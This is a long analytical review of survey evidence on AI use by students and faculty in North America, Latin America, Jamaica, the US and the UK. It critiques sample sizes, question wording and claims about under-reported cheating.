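All of these figures come from responses to one statement, "I would be disappointed if AI is prohibited in my institution." In the United States and Canada, 43% of students strongly disagreed with it and another 12% disagreed, for a total of 55%. But a student can disagree without wanting a ban. More than a third of students in the region said they don't use AI in their learning, and many of them may not care whether their university prohibits it. Some of the 55% would surely vote for a ban, but the council didn't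 ask students whether they wanted one.

The answers do show a large difference between regions in attachment to AI. In Latin America, 54% said they would be disappointed, compared with 33% in the United States and Canada. Only 15% in Latin America disagreed with the statement.

A second claim is that 57% of students lack clear guidance on using AI in assessments. The council asked students in how many of their assessments instructors clearly explain whether and how they may use AI, with five possible answers from "none of them" to "most of them". The only way to reach 57% from the published results is to add the 30% who answered "some of them" to groups of 15% and 12%, presumably those who answered "few" and "none". More than half of that 57% therefore do get clear guidance in some of their assessments.

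The council worded its explanation more carefully than its heading. It says that most students face "at least some assessments" without knowing whether AI is allowed, which is a fair reading. The College Fix quoted that sentence in full in its article but dropped the qualification in the line under its headline, which described most students as taking tests "without knowing whether AI is permitted".

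The third example is a chart of faculty AI use by years of teaching experience, which the council included to show that AI is not just for younger teachers. Use ranged from 69% among those with more than 25 years to 77% among those with 20 to 25. The council repeats next to the chart that 77% of all faculty use AI. The overall figure can't equal the highest group's figure unless nearly all faculty are in that group, so the chart and the overall figure must describe different sets of people.

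Latin America is again a likely explanation. In the Digital Education Council's *Resistance to AI* (2026), between 75% and 82% of Latin American faculty use AI, depending on experience. If the global chart leaves them out, the faculty in it should average about 73%, as in the swapped counts above, which fits a range of 69% to 77%. The council's conclusion would still hold, since use differs by less than ten points between levels of experience in both sets of data. But readers who take the chart as worldwide would misjudge how many faculty use AI.

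### The comparison with 2024 and 2025

The council surveyed students in 2024 and faculty in 2025, and it uses both surveys as a baseline. Student use rose from 86% to 88% and faculty use from 61% to 77%. The faculty increase looks dramatic, but it compares two very different groups. The 2025 survey had only 1,681 responses, according to the foreword of the Digital Education Council's *AI Meets Academia* (2025), and Latin Americans probably made up a much smaller part of them. The council's regional figures for faculty show how much this matters:

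| Faculty who use AI in teaching | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 62% | 78% | +16 |
| Asia-Pacific | 71% | 82% | +11 |
| Latin America | 72% | 79% | +7 |
| United States and Canada | 51% | 54% | +3 |
| All respondents pooled | 61% | 77% | +16 |
| Plain average of the four regions | 64% | 73% | +9 |

The pooled figure rose by 16 points, as much as the figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the region with the fastest growth. If each region had supplied the same share of respondents in both years, a rise that large would have required almost all respondents to work in that region, so the mix must have changed. In 2025 the pooled figure was below the simple average of the four regions, which means that low-use regions supplied more than an equal share of respondents. In 2026 it was above that average. Counting the four regions equally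 in both years gives an increase of about nine points.

Two of the Digital Education Council's articles on Latin America make the problem worse by comparing the region with the whole world. The council described the 79% of Latin American faculty as an 18% increase on the global figure for 2025, but Latin American faculty were already at 72% that year, so the region's increase was seven points. The council also presented the region's 92% of students as a 6% increase on the global 86% of 2024. Latin American students could have been above the world average in 2024 too, so that difference may not reflect any change over time.

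For students worldwide, the trend is even harder to read. In 2026 every region except Latin America was below the 86% that the council had reported for the whole world two years earlier. This is much more likely to be because different universities took part, whose students already used AI less, than because student use fell across most of the world while universities were adopting AI. The same change in participants could also have hidden a large increase. The rise from 86% to 88% is therefore not evidence that student use has levelled off, or that it is still growing.

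The share of faculty in the United States and Canada who use generative AI rose slightly, from 51% to 54%, while the share who expect to use it in future fell from 76% to 67%. KU Center for Teaching Excellence wrote that the number of faculty engaging with generative AI there had declined, but only expected use fell. If the 1,681 responses of 2025 were spread evenly over the four regions, each region had about 420. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of almost five points, so the rise in use could easily be chance. The nine-point fall in expected use is harder to explain by chance, though a different selection of universities could have produced it.

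## Jamaica: the University of Technology study

The Gleaner reported that 96% of secondary students, 100% of tertiary students and 86.7% of faculty in the Jamaican study used AI. The press accounts don't give the sample sizes, the names of the schools and universities, or the wording of the questions. Paul Golding, the principal investigator, is a professor of information systems at the University of Technology, Jamaica (UTech), and Tiou Clarke lectures in its College of Business and Management.

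Golding and Clarke had probably already presented some of these results at a symposium at UTech on 12 May 2026. The Jamaica Observer said beforehand that the event would present new research on AI adoption among "students, academics, and employees". Our Today's *PwC Jamaica Says Universities to Prioritise AI Fluency and Critical Thinking* (2026) reported afterwards that the findings concerned faculty and students "across tertiary institutions". Neither outlet published a figure or mentioned secondary schools, so the 96% may come from a different part of the project. If secondary and tertiary students answered different questionnaires, their percentages may not be comparable.

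"Academic tasks" could also cover many kinds of use. An earlier paper, *Higher Educational Institutions Students Co-Constructing Academic Integrity in Jamaica* (Clarke, 2025), listed the writing checker Grammarly alongside ChatGPT as an example of an AI tool. If the new questionnaire did the same, a student who only used Grammarly to correct an essay would count as an AI user.

The percentages put only loose limits on the sample sizes. The 86.7% could be 13 of 15 teachers or 26 of 30, and if fewer than 83 teachers responded, their number must be a multiple of 15. The smallest group of pupils that could give 96% is 23, if the newspaper rounded to a whole number. Both samples could have been much larger, but the decimal place in 86.7% is not evidence that they were.

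### What a result of 100% can support

The rule of thumb for a unanimous result, 1 − 3/*n*, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of all tertiary students use AI, and researchers pick *n* of them at random. The chance that the first one says yes is *p*, the chance that the first two both say yes is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all of them do is *p*ⁿ. The lowest plausible value of *p* is then the one at which a unanimous yes would occur only 5% of the time:

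$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.05^{1/n} \approx 1 - \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true share were below this limit, fewer than one random sample in 20 would be unanimous.

| Respondents, all of whom say yes | Lowest plausible share, exact | Rule of thumb | Chance of a unanimous yes if the true share is 95% |
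|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 97% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 99% | Almost nil |

The last column uses the share of UK undergraduates who use AI. If Jamaican students used it at the same rate, about one in five random samples of 30 would consist entirely of AI users. The Jamaican result is therefore hard to distinguish from the British one if the study had a few dozen respondents. A unanimous yes from several hundred would mean that use is higher in Jamaica or that the sample somehow missed the students who don't use AI.

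Sample size also matters when comparing secondary and tertiary students. Suppose Golding and Clarke had asked 100 of each and found four non-users, all at secondary schools. If the two groups were equally likely to use AI, all four non-users would be secondary students about 6% of the time by chance. The result would therefore be weak evidence that tertiary students use AI more.

All of this depends on random selection, because the calculation multiplies *p* by itself on the assumption that each person drawn has the same chance, *p*, of being a user. That assumption fails for volunteers. If 80% of a country's students used AI, and users were ten times as likely as non-users to fill in a questionnaire about it, nearly 98% of respondents would be users, and almost half of all samples of 30 would contain only users. In each of those samples, the rule would put the true share at 90% or more,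 at least ten points too high. A very large sample would include some non-users, but it would still show about 98% users instead of 80%. If non-users never replied, every sample would show 100%, whatever its size.

Clarke's earlier work includes both kinds of sample. *Undergraduate Students' Perception of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Clarke, 2025) surveyed a simple random sample of 262 of the 3,693 undergraduates at one Jamaican university. If all 262 had answered yes to a question, then by the rule, the true share at that university would be about 99% or more, assuming that students who declined to take part were no different from the rest.

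The other study, on AI policy, had 636 respondents at three institutions. Because formal access to the institutions was delayed, Clarke recruited off campus, using flyers with QR codes in commercial areas that students frequented. The first participants then referred others. Clarke matched the number of respondents to the size of each institution, which prevents one university from dominating the sample but doesn't correct for which students chose to scan the code. Clarke acknowledges the risk of selection bias. Women made up 77.8% of the sample, and 78.5% of respondents were taking applied or professional subjects such as engineering, business and information technology. If all 636 students had answered yes, the formula would give 99.5%, but that figure would have no statistical basis.

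The press accounts do not show which approach Golding and Clarke took in the new study. If they sampled whole classes, the rule would also need a smaller *n*. For Bulgaria, a within-school correlation of 0.05 produced a design effect of 9. With the same design effect here, 300 students would count as about 33, and the lowest plausible share would fall from 99% to 91%.

Clarke's random sample, which dates from September 2023 to February 2024, does not provide a baseline for the 100% either. Its closest result to a measure of use is that 68% of students identified ChatGPT as an AI tool and 10% identified Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, but recognising a tool is different from using it. The 68% may also understate how many recognised ChatGPT, because the shares for all the options add up to roughly 100%, so students may have had to pick just one.

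### From respondents to "Jamaica's students"

In its news report, The Gleaner used "respondents" only for faculty. For students, it stated that 96% and 100% "are already using" AI, without mentioning a sample. In an editorial two days later, it wrote of "100 per cent of students at universities and colleges" and, more broadly, of practically all the country's secondary and tertiary students. The Gleaner therefore began generalising beyond the sample in the news report, and made this explicit in the editorial by naming the country.

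The wording about faculty also changed, from "reported using" AI in the news report to "admitted to using" it in the editorial, which makes preparing lessons with AI sound like wrongdoing.

The Gleaner used the finding to argue that the education ministry should lead work on an AI policy for schools. That argument would be about as strong if 80% of students used AI. The exact figure matters more for students who don't use AI, because a ministry that believes every student already does has little reason to ask who lacks a device or an internet connection. A University of the West Indies survey of Jamaican adults found that the cost of devices and internet access was a barrier to AI use, according to a column in the Jamaica Observer (2026). Clarke collected answers online in both earlier studies. If the new study did the same, it would have been least likely to reach the students with the poorest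 access.

### AI use among Jamaicans in general

That survey of adults came from the university's Sir Arthur Lewis Institute of Social and Economic Studies. It covered 1,072 people aged 18 and over, in all 14 parishes, between October and December 2025. Readiness for AI was higher among younger, richer and tertiary-educated Jamaicans, which fits with high use among students. Only 6% had any formal training in AI, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). The press accounts do not give the share of adults who use AI, so adult use cannot be compared directly with the UTech figures.

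A second study sounds more comparable than it is. On 26 July 2026 the Jamaica Observer published "Survey finds Jamaicans scratching surface on AI usage", about research by the Jamaican company StarApple Analytics in collaboration with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Its main results were:

| Type of use | Share of AI conversations in Jamaica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Content creation and copywriting | 25.2% | 22.7% worldwide |
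| Education and learning | 17.4% | 9.3% in the United States |
| Software development | 13.5% | 11.5% worldwide |
| Homework help | 8.2% | Not given |

These are shares of conversations, not of people, so somebody who consults AI 50 times a day counts 50 times and somebody who never uses it isn't counted. Suppose 100 students each have one conversation a week about homework, and ten business owners each have 100 about marketing. Every student uses AI for homework, but homework makes up only 9% of conversations. The 8.2% is therefore compatible with the 96% and 100% from UTech, and would be equally compatible with much lower figures.

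The newspaper also wrote that Jamaicans "primarily use AI for homework assistance". Homework help was the largest single use, but it made up fewer than one in ten conversations. The data suggest that education accounts for a larger share of AI use in Jamaica than in the United States, though this might apply to only one product. Anthropic (2026) publishes breakdowns by country for its own chatbot, Claude, and if StarApple relied on those, the percentages describe Claude users. The pupils The Gleaner interviewed talked about ChatGPT and Gemini.

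StarApple has also estimated how many people use AI, though for the Caribbean as a whole. The Jamaica Observer (2026) reported in May that 13% of Caribbean adults aged 18 to 65 use generative AI, compared with about 55% worldwide. Later in the same article, the share of Caribbean people "actively using" it was 8.2%, and the worldwide share 16.3%. The newspaper explained neither the difference between the two sets of figures nor how StarApple arrived at its estimates. (The 8.2% for homework conversations in July is a different quantity that happens to have the same value.)

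AI use can be near-universal among students and low among adults overall, because most adults are not students. But if one adult in ten were a student and all of those students used AI, the 13% figure would mean that only about 3% of the remaining adults did. So either very few Caribbean adults outside education use AI, or the 13% is too low, or student use across the region is well below the UTech figure. Without a description of StarApple's method, there is no way to tell which.

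### What pupils believe about AI, and what happened to two of them

In a separate study, Golding found that between 50% and 60% of high school students believe AI is improving their mental acuity. The Gleaner did not explain the range, but Golding may have asked several questions or surveyed several groups. If these students resembled those in his study with Clarke, 96% of whom use AI, then at least 36% use AI without believing that it improves their mental acuity.

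The finding is about pupils' opinions, and Golding would have needed a test to measure acuity itself. A pupil who finishes an essay faster with ChatGPT may well feel sharper, whether or not they could now write a better essay alone. Students can also see both a benefit and a drawback. In Clarke's random sample of undergraduates, the statement that AI had enhanced their education scored an average of 3.75 out of 5, and the statement that relying on it too much might make students less self-reliant scored 4.02.

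Alexander Ashley, a 15-year-old at Jonathan Grant High School in St Catherine, told The Gleaner that he did very well in his take-home assignments in the first term of grade 10, but his final grades were much worse. He blamed his habit of having ChatGPT and Gemini do the assignments. With an essay that AI has written, he said, "yuh nuh really have it inna your head" when the Caribbean Examinations Council's exams come. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI not the problem* (2026) reported that the council is scrapping its traditional school-based assessments because of AI. Ashley now asks AI to comment on work he has already done, summarise documents and set him practice tests, and says his results have gradually improved.

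His classmate Kcamoni Henry, 17, used to paste homework questions into ChatGPT and copy the answers. Teachers penalised him for plagiarism, and he now uses AI to understand a question before answering it in his own words. He did not mention a gap between homework and exam marks.

A teacher of English language and literature at a Kingston high school described a similar problem to the newspaper. About two years ago she stopped setting written homework and moved extended writing into the classroom. She said her students now take a long time to process a question and get frustrated easily, and that even above-average students sometimes get stuck when they have to infer something from a text. She acknowledged that some students had always struggled this way but said they used to be a minority.

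These accounts suggest how AI could raise homework marks without a matching rise in exam marks, but they are only testimony. The newspaper printed none of the marks, and both pupils attend the same school. Many pupils did better on take-home work than in exams long before ChatGPT, because it allows more time, notes and help from relatives. Ashley had also just started a new grade, and he changed his study habits at the same time as his use of AI. The teacher no longer sets the homework that would let her compare the two kinds of writing.

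Researchers could look for the same pattern in school records by checking whether the gap between homework and exam marks has widened since 2022. Comparing AI users with non-users would be harder. If 96% of pupils use AI, a school of 500 has about 20 who don't, and they probably differ from their classmates in other ways, such as whether they have a phone.

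## College students in the United States

Probably 85% to 90% of American college students use AI for their studies at least occasionally, and more than half use it every week. The first estimate is based on two surveys. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) reports that 85% of students surveyed by the news site Inside Higher Ed had used generative AI for coursework in the past 12 months. That survey covered 1,047 students from 166 two- and four-year institutions, according to eWeek's *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'*. In the other survey, by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 13% of students said they never use AI for schoolwork.

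The weekly figure comes from Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, based on an October 2025 survey of 1,433 students. Of these students, 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly and about one in five used it daily. Daily use was more common among men (27%) than women (17%). Students of business, technology and engineering used AI most often.

Use was lower in spring 2024, when Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Maya L. Kapoor reported for Berkeley that about two thirds used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least monthly. Those 20 universities are not typical of American colleges, so the size of the increase since then is uncertain.

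All of these students reported their own behaviour, but an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont provides a rare observed figure. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on the screen. About 70% of this group used AI. The other 30% may well use it for other work, but the result shows that even students with easy access to AI don't use it for every assignment.

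### The Dartmouth survey

The most detailed recent survey of what American students do with AI is by Bruce Sacerdote and Mason Parris-Bacon of Dartmouth College, who published the first results in autumn 2026. Dartmouth paid for it and plans to repeat it every year. It has three separate samples:

| Sample | Respondents | Start of fieldwork | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at four-year colleges across the country | 1,003 | September 2026 | Yes |
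| Dartmouth undergraduates | 1,201 | June 2026 | No |
| Students about to enter Dartmouth | 332 | June 2026 | No |

The national sample came from a panel of students run by the survey company College Pulse. Students who join such a panel may differ from other students in their attitudes to AI, and weighting can't correct for that. The sample also leaves out two-year colleges.

About a quarter of Dartmouth's undergraduates responded to the survey, for which the college offered a $20 gift card. Women made up 56% of the sample but 50% of the student body, and international students made up 26% of the sample but 13% of the student body. In their abstract, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon describe the third group as graduating high school seniors, but all of them had a place at a highly selective college, so their answers are a poor guide to American high school graduates in general.

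The survey asked students about particular tasks, first for their peers and then for themselves. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reported these results for the national sample:

| Task | Do it themselves | Say their peers do it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | −3 |
| Summarise readings | 39% | 60% | 21 |
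| Outline papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| Draft essays | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| Get problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% | 38 |
| Copy and paste AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% | 42 |

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon distinguish uses that probably help learning, such as making practice quizzes and study guides, from uses that probably harm it, such as copying answers with little thought. Whitford reports that they count explanations and outlines as potentially helpful, and essay drafts, problem-set answers and summaries of assigned readings as potentially harmful. These categories are the researchers' judgement, since the survey didn't test what students had learned. Summaries could fit either category, because a student can use one to replace a reading or to prepare for it.

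Dartmouth announced that few students say they use AI to cut corners, citing the 8% and the 11%. This is true of the two most blatant uses, but 23% of students have AI draft essays and 39% have it summarise readings, so how many cut corners depends on which tasks count as doing so.

The wording of a question matters just as much. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 60% of students who used AI said they used it to solve quantitative or mathematical problems. The Dartmouth question got 11%, no doubt largely because it described students who take no time to understand the answer. "Writing" is also a broad term. At Michigan, 63% of AI users had it help with writing or editing, and 80% of those used it for final proofreading and copy-editing.

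In the national sample, 84% of students agreed that using AI for writing can hurt the development of students' writing skills. Among Dartmouth undergraduates, 92% agreed. The survey's most quoted result is the Dartmouth figure, reported as 92% of students agreeing that AI harms writing. The paper's abstract gives the 92% without saying that it is for Dartmouth only. Students who agree that AI can hurt writing skills may still use it for proofreading, or believe that it harms only people who let it write whole essays. The survey question measures how widespread the worry is, not how much students' writing has suffered.

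### Differences by subject

At Dartmouth, 70% of science students said AI deepens understanding, compared with 48% in the arts and humanities. Science students were also more likely to say it made them more confident in their reasoning (57% compared with 40%). Across 24 opinion questions, the differences between fields were twice as large as those between class years.

The national sample is much less useful for such comparisons. Only 4% of it, or about 40 students, studied arts and humanities. Even if College Pulse had chosen them at random, a result of 50% in a group that small would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

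Other surveys show that use differs by subject as well as opinion. *Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026* (Henricksen et al., 2026) found that 84% of 329 undergraduates at one American university used AI at least weekly, but only about half of the 59 who studied humanities and arts did. A survey that recruits many engineers will therefore find more AI use than one that recruits many historians.

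Lower use doesn't necessarily mean less cheating. In Chirikov's survey, cheating with AI was more common outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, possibly because a chatbot can write a whole essay but students still have to do laboratory work by hand.

### What students admit and what they believe of their peers

The gap between what students report about their own AI use and their peers' is widest for the least respectable tasks and disappears for the most respectable one, as one would expect if students were hiding their own misuse. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think concealment is "undoubtedly" part of the explanation, but also suggest that students may overestimate how often their peers cheat.

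The two columns of answers support the second explanation. Students' reports of their own use range from 8% to 61% depending on the task, while their reports about peers stay between 49% and 60%. If the peer answers were accurate, copying and pasting AI text would be nearly as common as asking for an explanation. It seems more likely that many students have a general impression that "everyone uses AI" and apply it to every task.

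Some may also have had a single bad example in mind. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon raise this possibility themselves. Suppose a share *q* of students copy and paste, and each respondent knows the habits of *k* peers, who behave independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the peers copies is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If *q* is 8%, a respondent needs to know only eight or nine peers for this chance to reach 50%. So half of all students could truthfully say they know somebody who does it, even if the 8% is exactly right. But the same eight peers would almost certainly include one who uses AI to explain concepts, and only 58% of students said their peers do that. Knowing one person who misuses AI therefore can't explain the whole pattern unless students applied a looser standard to misuse than to other tasks. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon argue similarly, noting that the rates students report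 for themselves and for their peers match well on other questions.

The University of Chicago study has a related problem. About 60% of students reported using AI, but about 90% attributed it to their peers. According to The Hechinger Report, the 338 respondents said whether they believed the *average* student on campus used AI. If 60% of students use it, the average student does, so every respondent could correctly say yes. The two figures would have to match only if the second question had asked what share of students use AI.

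The Chicago researchers also found a gap in reported frequency, which is harder to dismiss. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas said that students' median estimate for their peers was four to five days a week, while their most common answer for themselves was zero to one. He believes the true share of users is close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he walks through his class. But students see those laptops too, which could lead them to overestimate their peers' use.

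In the second Chicago survey, 98 undergraduates gave their explanations for the gap. Most attributed it to shame, but they were again guessing about other people, so their answers can't settle the matter either. One respondent thought that only a small portion of students relied on AI for coursework and that this group led some students to assume most did.

Researchers have found that students also often overestimate how much their peers drink, as The Hechinger Report noted, and that those who think everyone drinks heavily are more likely to do so themselves. Beliefs about peers may influence AI use in a similar way, since 39% of the national sample in the Dartmouth survey felt they had to use AI because their peers did.

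### Evidence on under-reporting

One way to separate the two explanations is to let students admit something without revealing it. In a *list experiment*, researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I have handed in work written by AI". Everyone reports only *how many* of the statements are true of them. The estimated share of students who did the sensitive thing is the difference between the two averages:

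$$\text{share} = \text{average with the sensitive statement} - \text{average without it}$$

If the averages are 2.10 and 1.86, for instance, the estimate is 24%, although nobody can tell which students it includes.

Nguyen and Goto (2024) tried this with undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023 and found that students conceal cheating with AI when asked directly (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*). *Research*, an article about the study in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, put the true rate at nearly three times what students admit. If the same were true of the American sample, the share who copy and paste would rise from 8% to 24%, and the share who take problem-set answers would rise from 11% to 33%. Both would still be well below the rates students report for their peers.

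Chirikov's team also used an indirect method to estimate that at least 9% of AI users had cheated with AI. The estimate was 26% for daily users and 7% for monthly users. Chirikov calls these numbers conservative, because they count only students who recognised that their use of AI was not allowed. The estimates also date from spring 2024, when fewer students used AI.

Chat logs provide a more direct check. In the Middlebury experiment, the logs showed that 29% of students with access to AI had it draft text and 23% had it edit text, but only 17% and 14% reported doing so in the questionnaire. The students answered it minutes after finishing the task, and they had no punishment to fear because they had explicit permission to use AI. Some may have under-reported out of embarrassment, and others may not have thought of what they did as drafting.

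The log figure for drafting is 1.7 times the reported one. If the same ratio held for the Dartmouth survey, the share of students who draft essays with AI would be 39% instead of 23%, about halfway to the 54% that students report for their peers. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio comes from one assignment at one college.

Computer records can also show behaviour on a much larger scale. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On a separate placement test, response times to word problems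 also fell among unsupervised students, but not among supervised ones. These results are strong evidence that students use AI to get answers.

It doesn't reveal how many students do so. The researchers averaged the logarithm of the time spent, and the fall of 26.9% corresponds to a drop of 0.312 in that average. If a share *s* of attempts involves AI, and each of those takes a fraction *r* of the usual time, then

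$$s \times \ln(1/r) = 0.312$$

Students would need to use AI on about 14% of attempts to produce the fall if it cuts the time to a tenth, or on 45% if it only halves the time. Rismanchian and colleagues also cite a study in which more than half of the students who had clearly used AI denied it.

Other studies found little or no tendency to overestimate peers' use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that students at a selective American college estimated that 64.5% of their peers used AI, while 62.0% reported using it themselves. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), 75% of computing and engineering students used AI for homework at least occasionally, but about half of them thought that fewer than three quarters of their peers did. Both studies asked about ordinary use, for which the Dartmouth survey found no gap between estimated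 and reported use.

Students may underestimate their peers' AI use if those peers hide it. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who openly used AI themselves, so students may learn about their peers' use mostly from a small and untypical circle.

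This evidence suggests that students under-report misuse by a factor of perhaps two or three, but under-reporting would have to be by a factor of four to six to explain the largest gaps in the Dartmouth survey. The rest probably comes from students overestimating how much their peers misuse AI and from loosely worded questions about peers. A better test would combine a list experiment on a national sample with a question such as "Of the ten students you know best, how many have done this?" The list experiment should give a figure near 50% for copying and pasting if under-reporting explains the gap, but the figure should stay near 8% if overestimation does, and chat logs from a random sample of students should then show a similar rate.

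Dartmouth recommends telling students what their peers report, hoping to relieve the pressure to keep up. This makes sense if students overestimate misuse, but if the figure is only 8% mostly because students deny their own misuse, publicising it would falsely reassure them.

### "Nearly a third" and "over 95%"

On 4 August 2026, Scripps News published *Nearly a third of college students use AI* (Broderick, 2026), whose headline says they do so "as part of daily life". The study behind it covered only students at American University's Kogod School of Business in Washington. The story, which local stations such as TMJ4 carried, names the school but doesn't mention that all the respondents studied there.

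Eid, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked students how many times a week they used AI for school, internships or jobs. In 2026, 29% answered 11 or more times, up from 6.2% in 2024. The sample of 483 students that Axios reported is the total for three years. The 2026 percentages fit a group of 207, so "nearly a third of college students" would be about 60 people at one business school. The researchers surveyed whoever was in class each spring instead of following the same students, so the study can't show how any individual's habits changed.

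Kogod's students had unusual encouragement to use AI. The school gave all of them free access to the paid version of the AI search tool Perplexity, and 86% had used it for academic work in the past six months. Professors posted the questionnaire link so that students could respond in class. The school's interim dean told Axios that faculty had accepted that students would use AI and now teach with it. Students there have less reason to hide their AI use than students whose professors have banned it.

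In the Kogod survey, 43.5% of students said they had at some time used AI as a shortcut or substitute for their own work. Only 8% in the Dartmouth survey copy and paste, but the Kogod figure includes students who used AI this way even once. Of the students who said yes to the Kogod question, 79.5% gave lack of time as a reason.

Coursera, which sells online courses, reported even higher AI use. More than 95% of the 4,200 students and faculty it surveyed in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Saudi Arabia and Mexico used AI tools in an educational context. This figure combines students and faculty from all five countries. If each country supplied a fifth of the respondents and everyone outside the United States used AI, the total would be 95% even if only 75% of the American respondents did.

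These figures can all be correct alongside the 65% that the Digital Education Council found in the United States and Canada:

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Education Council | Students at participating universities, US and Canada | Any use in learning | 65% |
| Inside Higher Ed | 1,047 US students, 166 institutions | Use for coursework in the past year | 85% |
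| Gallup | 1,433 US students | Use in coursework at least weekly | 57% |
| Eid and colleagues | 207 business students at one US school | Any use in a week for school or work | 95.7% |
| Eid and colleagues | The same 207 students | Use 11 or more times a week | 29% |
| Coursera | 4,200 students and faculty, five countries | Use in an educational context | Over 95% |

The 29%, 57% and 85% figures don't conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. But the council's question was broader than Inside Higher Ed's, so wording can't explain why its figure was lower, at 65% compared with 85%. Anyone who has used AI for coursework in the past year should also say they have used it in their learning. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of students answered the two surveys. Some students may also have been less willing to admit AI use in a survey that reached them through their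 own university.

Most of the sponsors stand to benefit from high figures. Coursera offers courses on generative AI for teachers, and its report recommends training faculty in AI. The plagiarism-detection firm Copyleaks sells AI detection, so it benefits if people believe that many students use AI. It found that nearly all students had used AI for coursework at least once and that 29% used it daily, according to EdScoop's *Nearly one-third of university students use AI daily, study shows*. But the Digital Education Council also offers universities help with AI, and it reported the table's lowest figure for any use of AI, so a sponsor's interest alone is a poor reason to reject a result.

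### Faculty

Estimates for American faculty vary even more. According to Coursera, 75% of American educators use AI "often" or "always" in their work, but the Digital Education Council found that 54% of faculty in the United States and Canada use it in their teaching at all.

The American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University surveyed 1,057 American faculty in November 2025 and published the results in January 2026. *The AI Challenge*, by Watson and Rainie, reports that 31% used generative AI at least daily, 20% several times a week and 23% less often, while 26% never used it. Among those who taught arts and humanities, 40% never used it. Of all respondents, 32% said they did not use it for teaching and learning, which suggests that roughly two thirds did. The respondents were people known to AAC&U, and Watson and Rainie state that the results can't be generalised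 to all faculty.

Most of these faculty believed that half or fewer of their colleagues used generative AI, although 74% used it themselves. This is the reverse of the pattern among students. Faculty who use AI may have been more willing to answer the survey, or they may not mention their use at work, so their colleagues underestimate how many use it.

Of the respondents, 78% said cheating had increased on their campus since generative AI became widely available, and 73% had dealt with such cases themselves. Most also expected AI to make students rely on it too much (95%) and to weaken their critical thinking (90%). In a College Board (2026) survey of more than 3,000 faculty, 74% said students were using AI to write essays. This figure doesn't measure how many students do so, because a lecturer with 100 students could say yes after seeing only one or two such essays.

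Faculty also disagree about what counts as cheating. In the AAC&U and Elon survey, 52% said a student who follows a detailed AI-generated outline when writing a paper is cheating, while the rest thought it legitimate or weren't sure. In Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey, 35% of students used AI for outlines, which Whitford lists among the potentially helpful uses. Among faculty, 45% considered it legitimate to feed a finished paper into AI and make the edits it recommends. So two students who do the same thing could answer differently when asked in a survey whether they have cheated, and both could be right under the rules of their own course.

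## Undergraduates in the United Kingdom, year by year

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has published a survey of undergraduates' AI use every year since 2024. Kortext, a company that sells AI study tools to universities, has sponsored all three editions. A yearly survey can show whether use is growing only if the questions stay the same and the students sampled are similar each year.

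*Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) reported that 53% of students had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The figure rose to 88% in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and 94% in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026).

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
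| Polling organisation | UCAS, the university admissions service | Savanta, a research company | Savanta |
| Undergraduates | 1,250 | 1,041 | 1,054 |
| Used AI in at least one way | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Used generative AI to help with assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Put AI-generated text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |

### Whether the questions stayed the same

The question behind the 66%, 92% and 95% figures changed. In 2024 Freeman asked what students had used AI for "since beginning your studies". A year later he asked about "this academic year", which in December meant about three months. The list of uses in the published results also grew, from six to ten and then to 13. The shorter period should lower the percentage and the longer list should raise it, so the 66% and 92% aren't strictly comparable.

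This question covers hobbies and paid work as well as study, and its examples include Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube. A student who has never used a chatbot could therefore be counted in the 95%. The figure for assessed work is a better guide to how many students use generative AI for their degree.

HEPI kept the wording of the question about assessed work ("which of the following have you ever done?") but added the answer option "structure my thoughts" in 2025, and options for searching the internet and making visual aids or other media in 2026.

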